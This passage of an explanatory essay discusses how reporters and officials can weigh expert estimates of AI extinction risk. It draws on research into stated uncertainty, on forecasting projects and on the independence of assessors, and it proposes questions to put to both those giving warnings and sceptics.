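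Speakers often leave out their uncertainty for fear of losing trust, as CERN's officials did when they rounded a tiny risk down to zero. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this fear was justified in five experiments with 5,780 participants, one of them on the BBC News website. They showed people facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of their uncertainty. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but hardly reduced their trust in it or its source. Vague wording, such as saying there was "some uncertainty", reduced trust more.

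These findings apply only partly to AI extinction. A town that ignores a tornado warning soon learns whether it was right to, but nobody would be left to confirm a correct warning of extinction. The public can therefore only ever see warnings that look like false alarms. Surviving the next ten years would also be weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that his 10 percent is correct and that there is practically no risk. If everyone is still alive ten years later, the listener should lower the chance that Hubinger was right only from 50 to 47 percent. Many people will probably lower it much more. They are especially likely to discount Coxon's claim too much because it includes the phrase "by the end of the decade", although he wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone by then.

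The research on stated uncertainty is somewhat encouraging for speakers, but van der Bles and colleagues studied ranges around measured quantities. "Researchers' answers mostly run from 1 to 25 percent" is a similar statement because it describes a survey. "My estimate is 10 percent" looks equally precise but is not based on a measurement.

### What to ask the speaker

The economist Tim Harford wondered in the *Financial Times* whether swapping estimates was a good way to start serious conversations about AI "or a good way to avoid them" (*The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). He described a more useful exercise, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which forecasters predict AI disasters of every size from a thousand deaths up. Smaller disasters can be observed, so forecasters can learn whether they are exaggerating. The project's AI forecasters put the chance that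 AI will kill about a tenth of humanity by 2050 at under 5 percent.

Reporters could ask for the same kind of detail.

| Question | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| What exactly do you expect, by when, and under what conditions? | Whether the speaker means extinction or something survivable, and "could" or "probably will" |
| What have you seen that outsiders have not, and who could confirm it? | Which part is testimony and which part is a forecast |
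| What should happen in the next two years if you are right, and what would lower your estimate? | Whether anyone can check the claim before it is too late |
| How did you reach your view, and which informed colleagues disagree? | Whether the speaker adds anything to earlier warnings |
| What do you and your employer gain or lose if people believe you? | How likely the speaker would be to warn if there were no danger |

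Freethink's writer recommends asking who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the speaker's work. These questions help a reader judge the source, but a reader who asked nothing else would learn very little about AI.

Officials can investigate further than reporters because they can demand documents and send in inspectors. Benton wanted companies to disclose how close they were to building systems that improve themselves, report accidents and near-misses, and let independent assessors verify that they met minimum standards. Sacks objected that METR, one likely assessor, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Benton's move from Anthropic to METR gives some support to that objection. Governments could address this by employing assessors with no ties to the companies, if they can find enough qualified people.

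Reporters could ask sceptics the same questions. They could ask Sacks what evidence would persuade him that the fears are not a panic, or ask Trump what an AI system would have to do before he stopped calling the fears a hoax.
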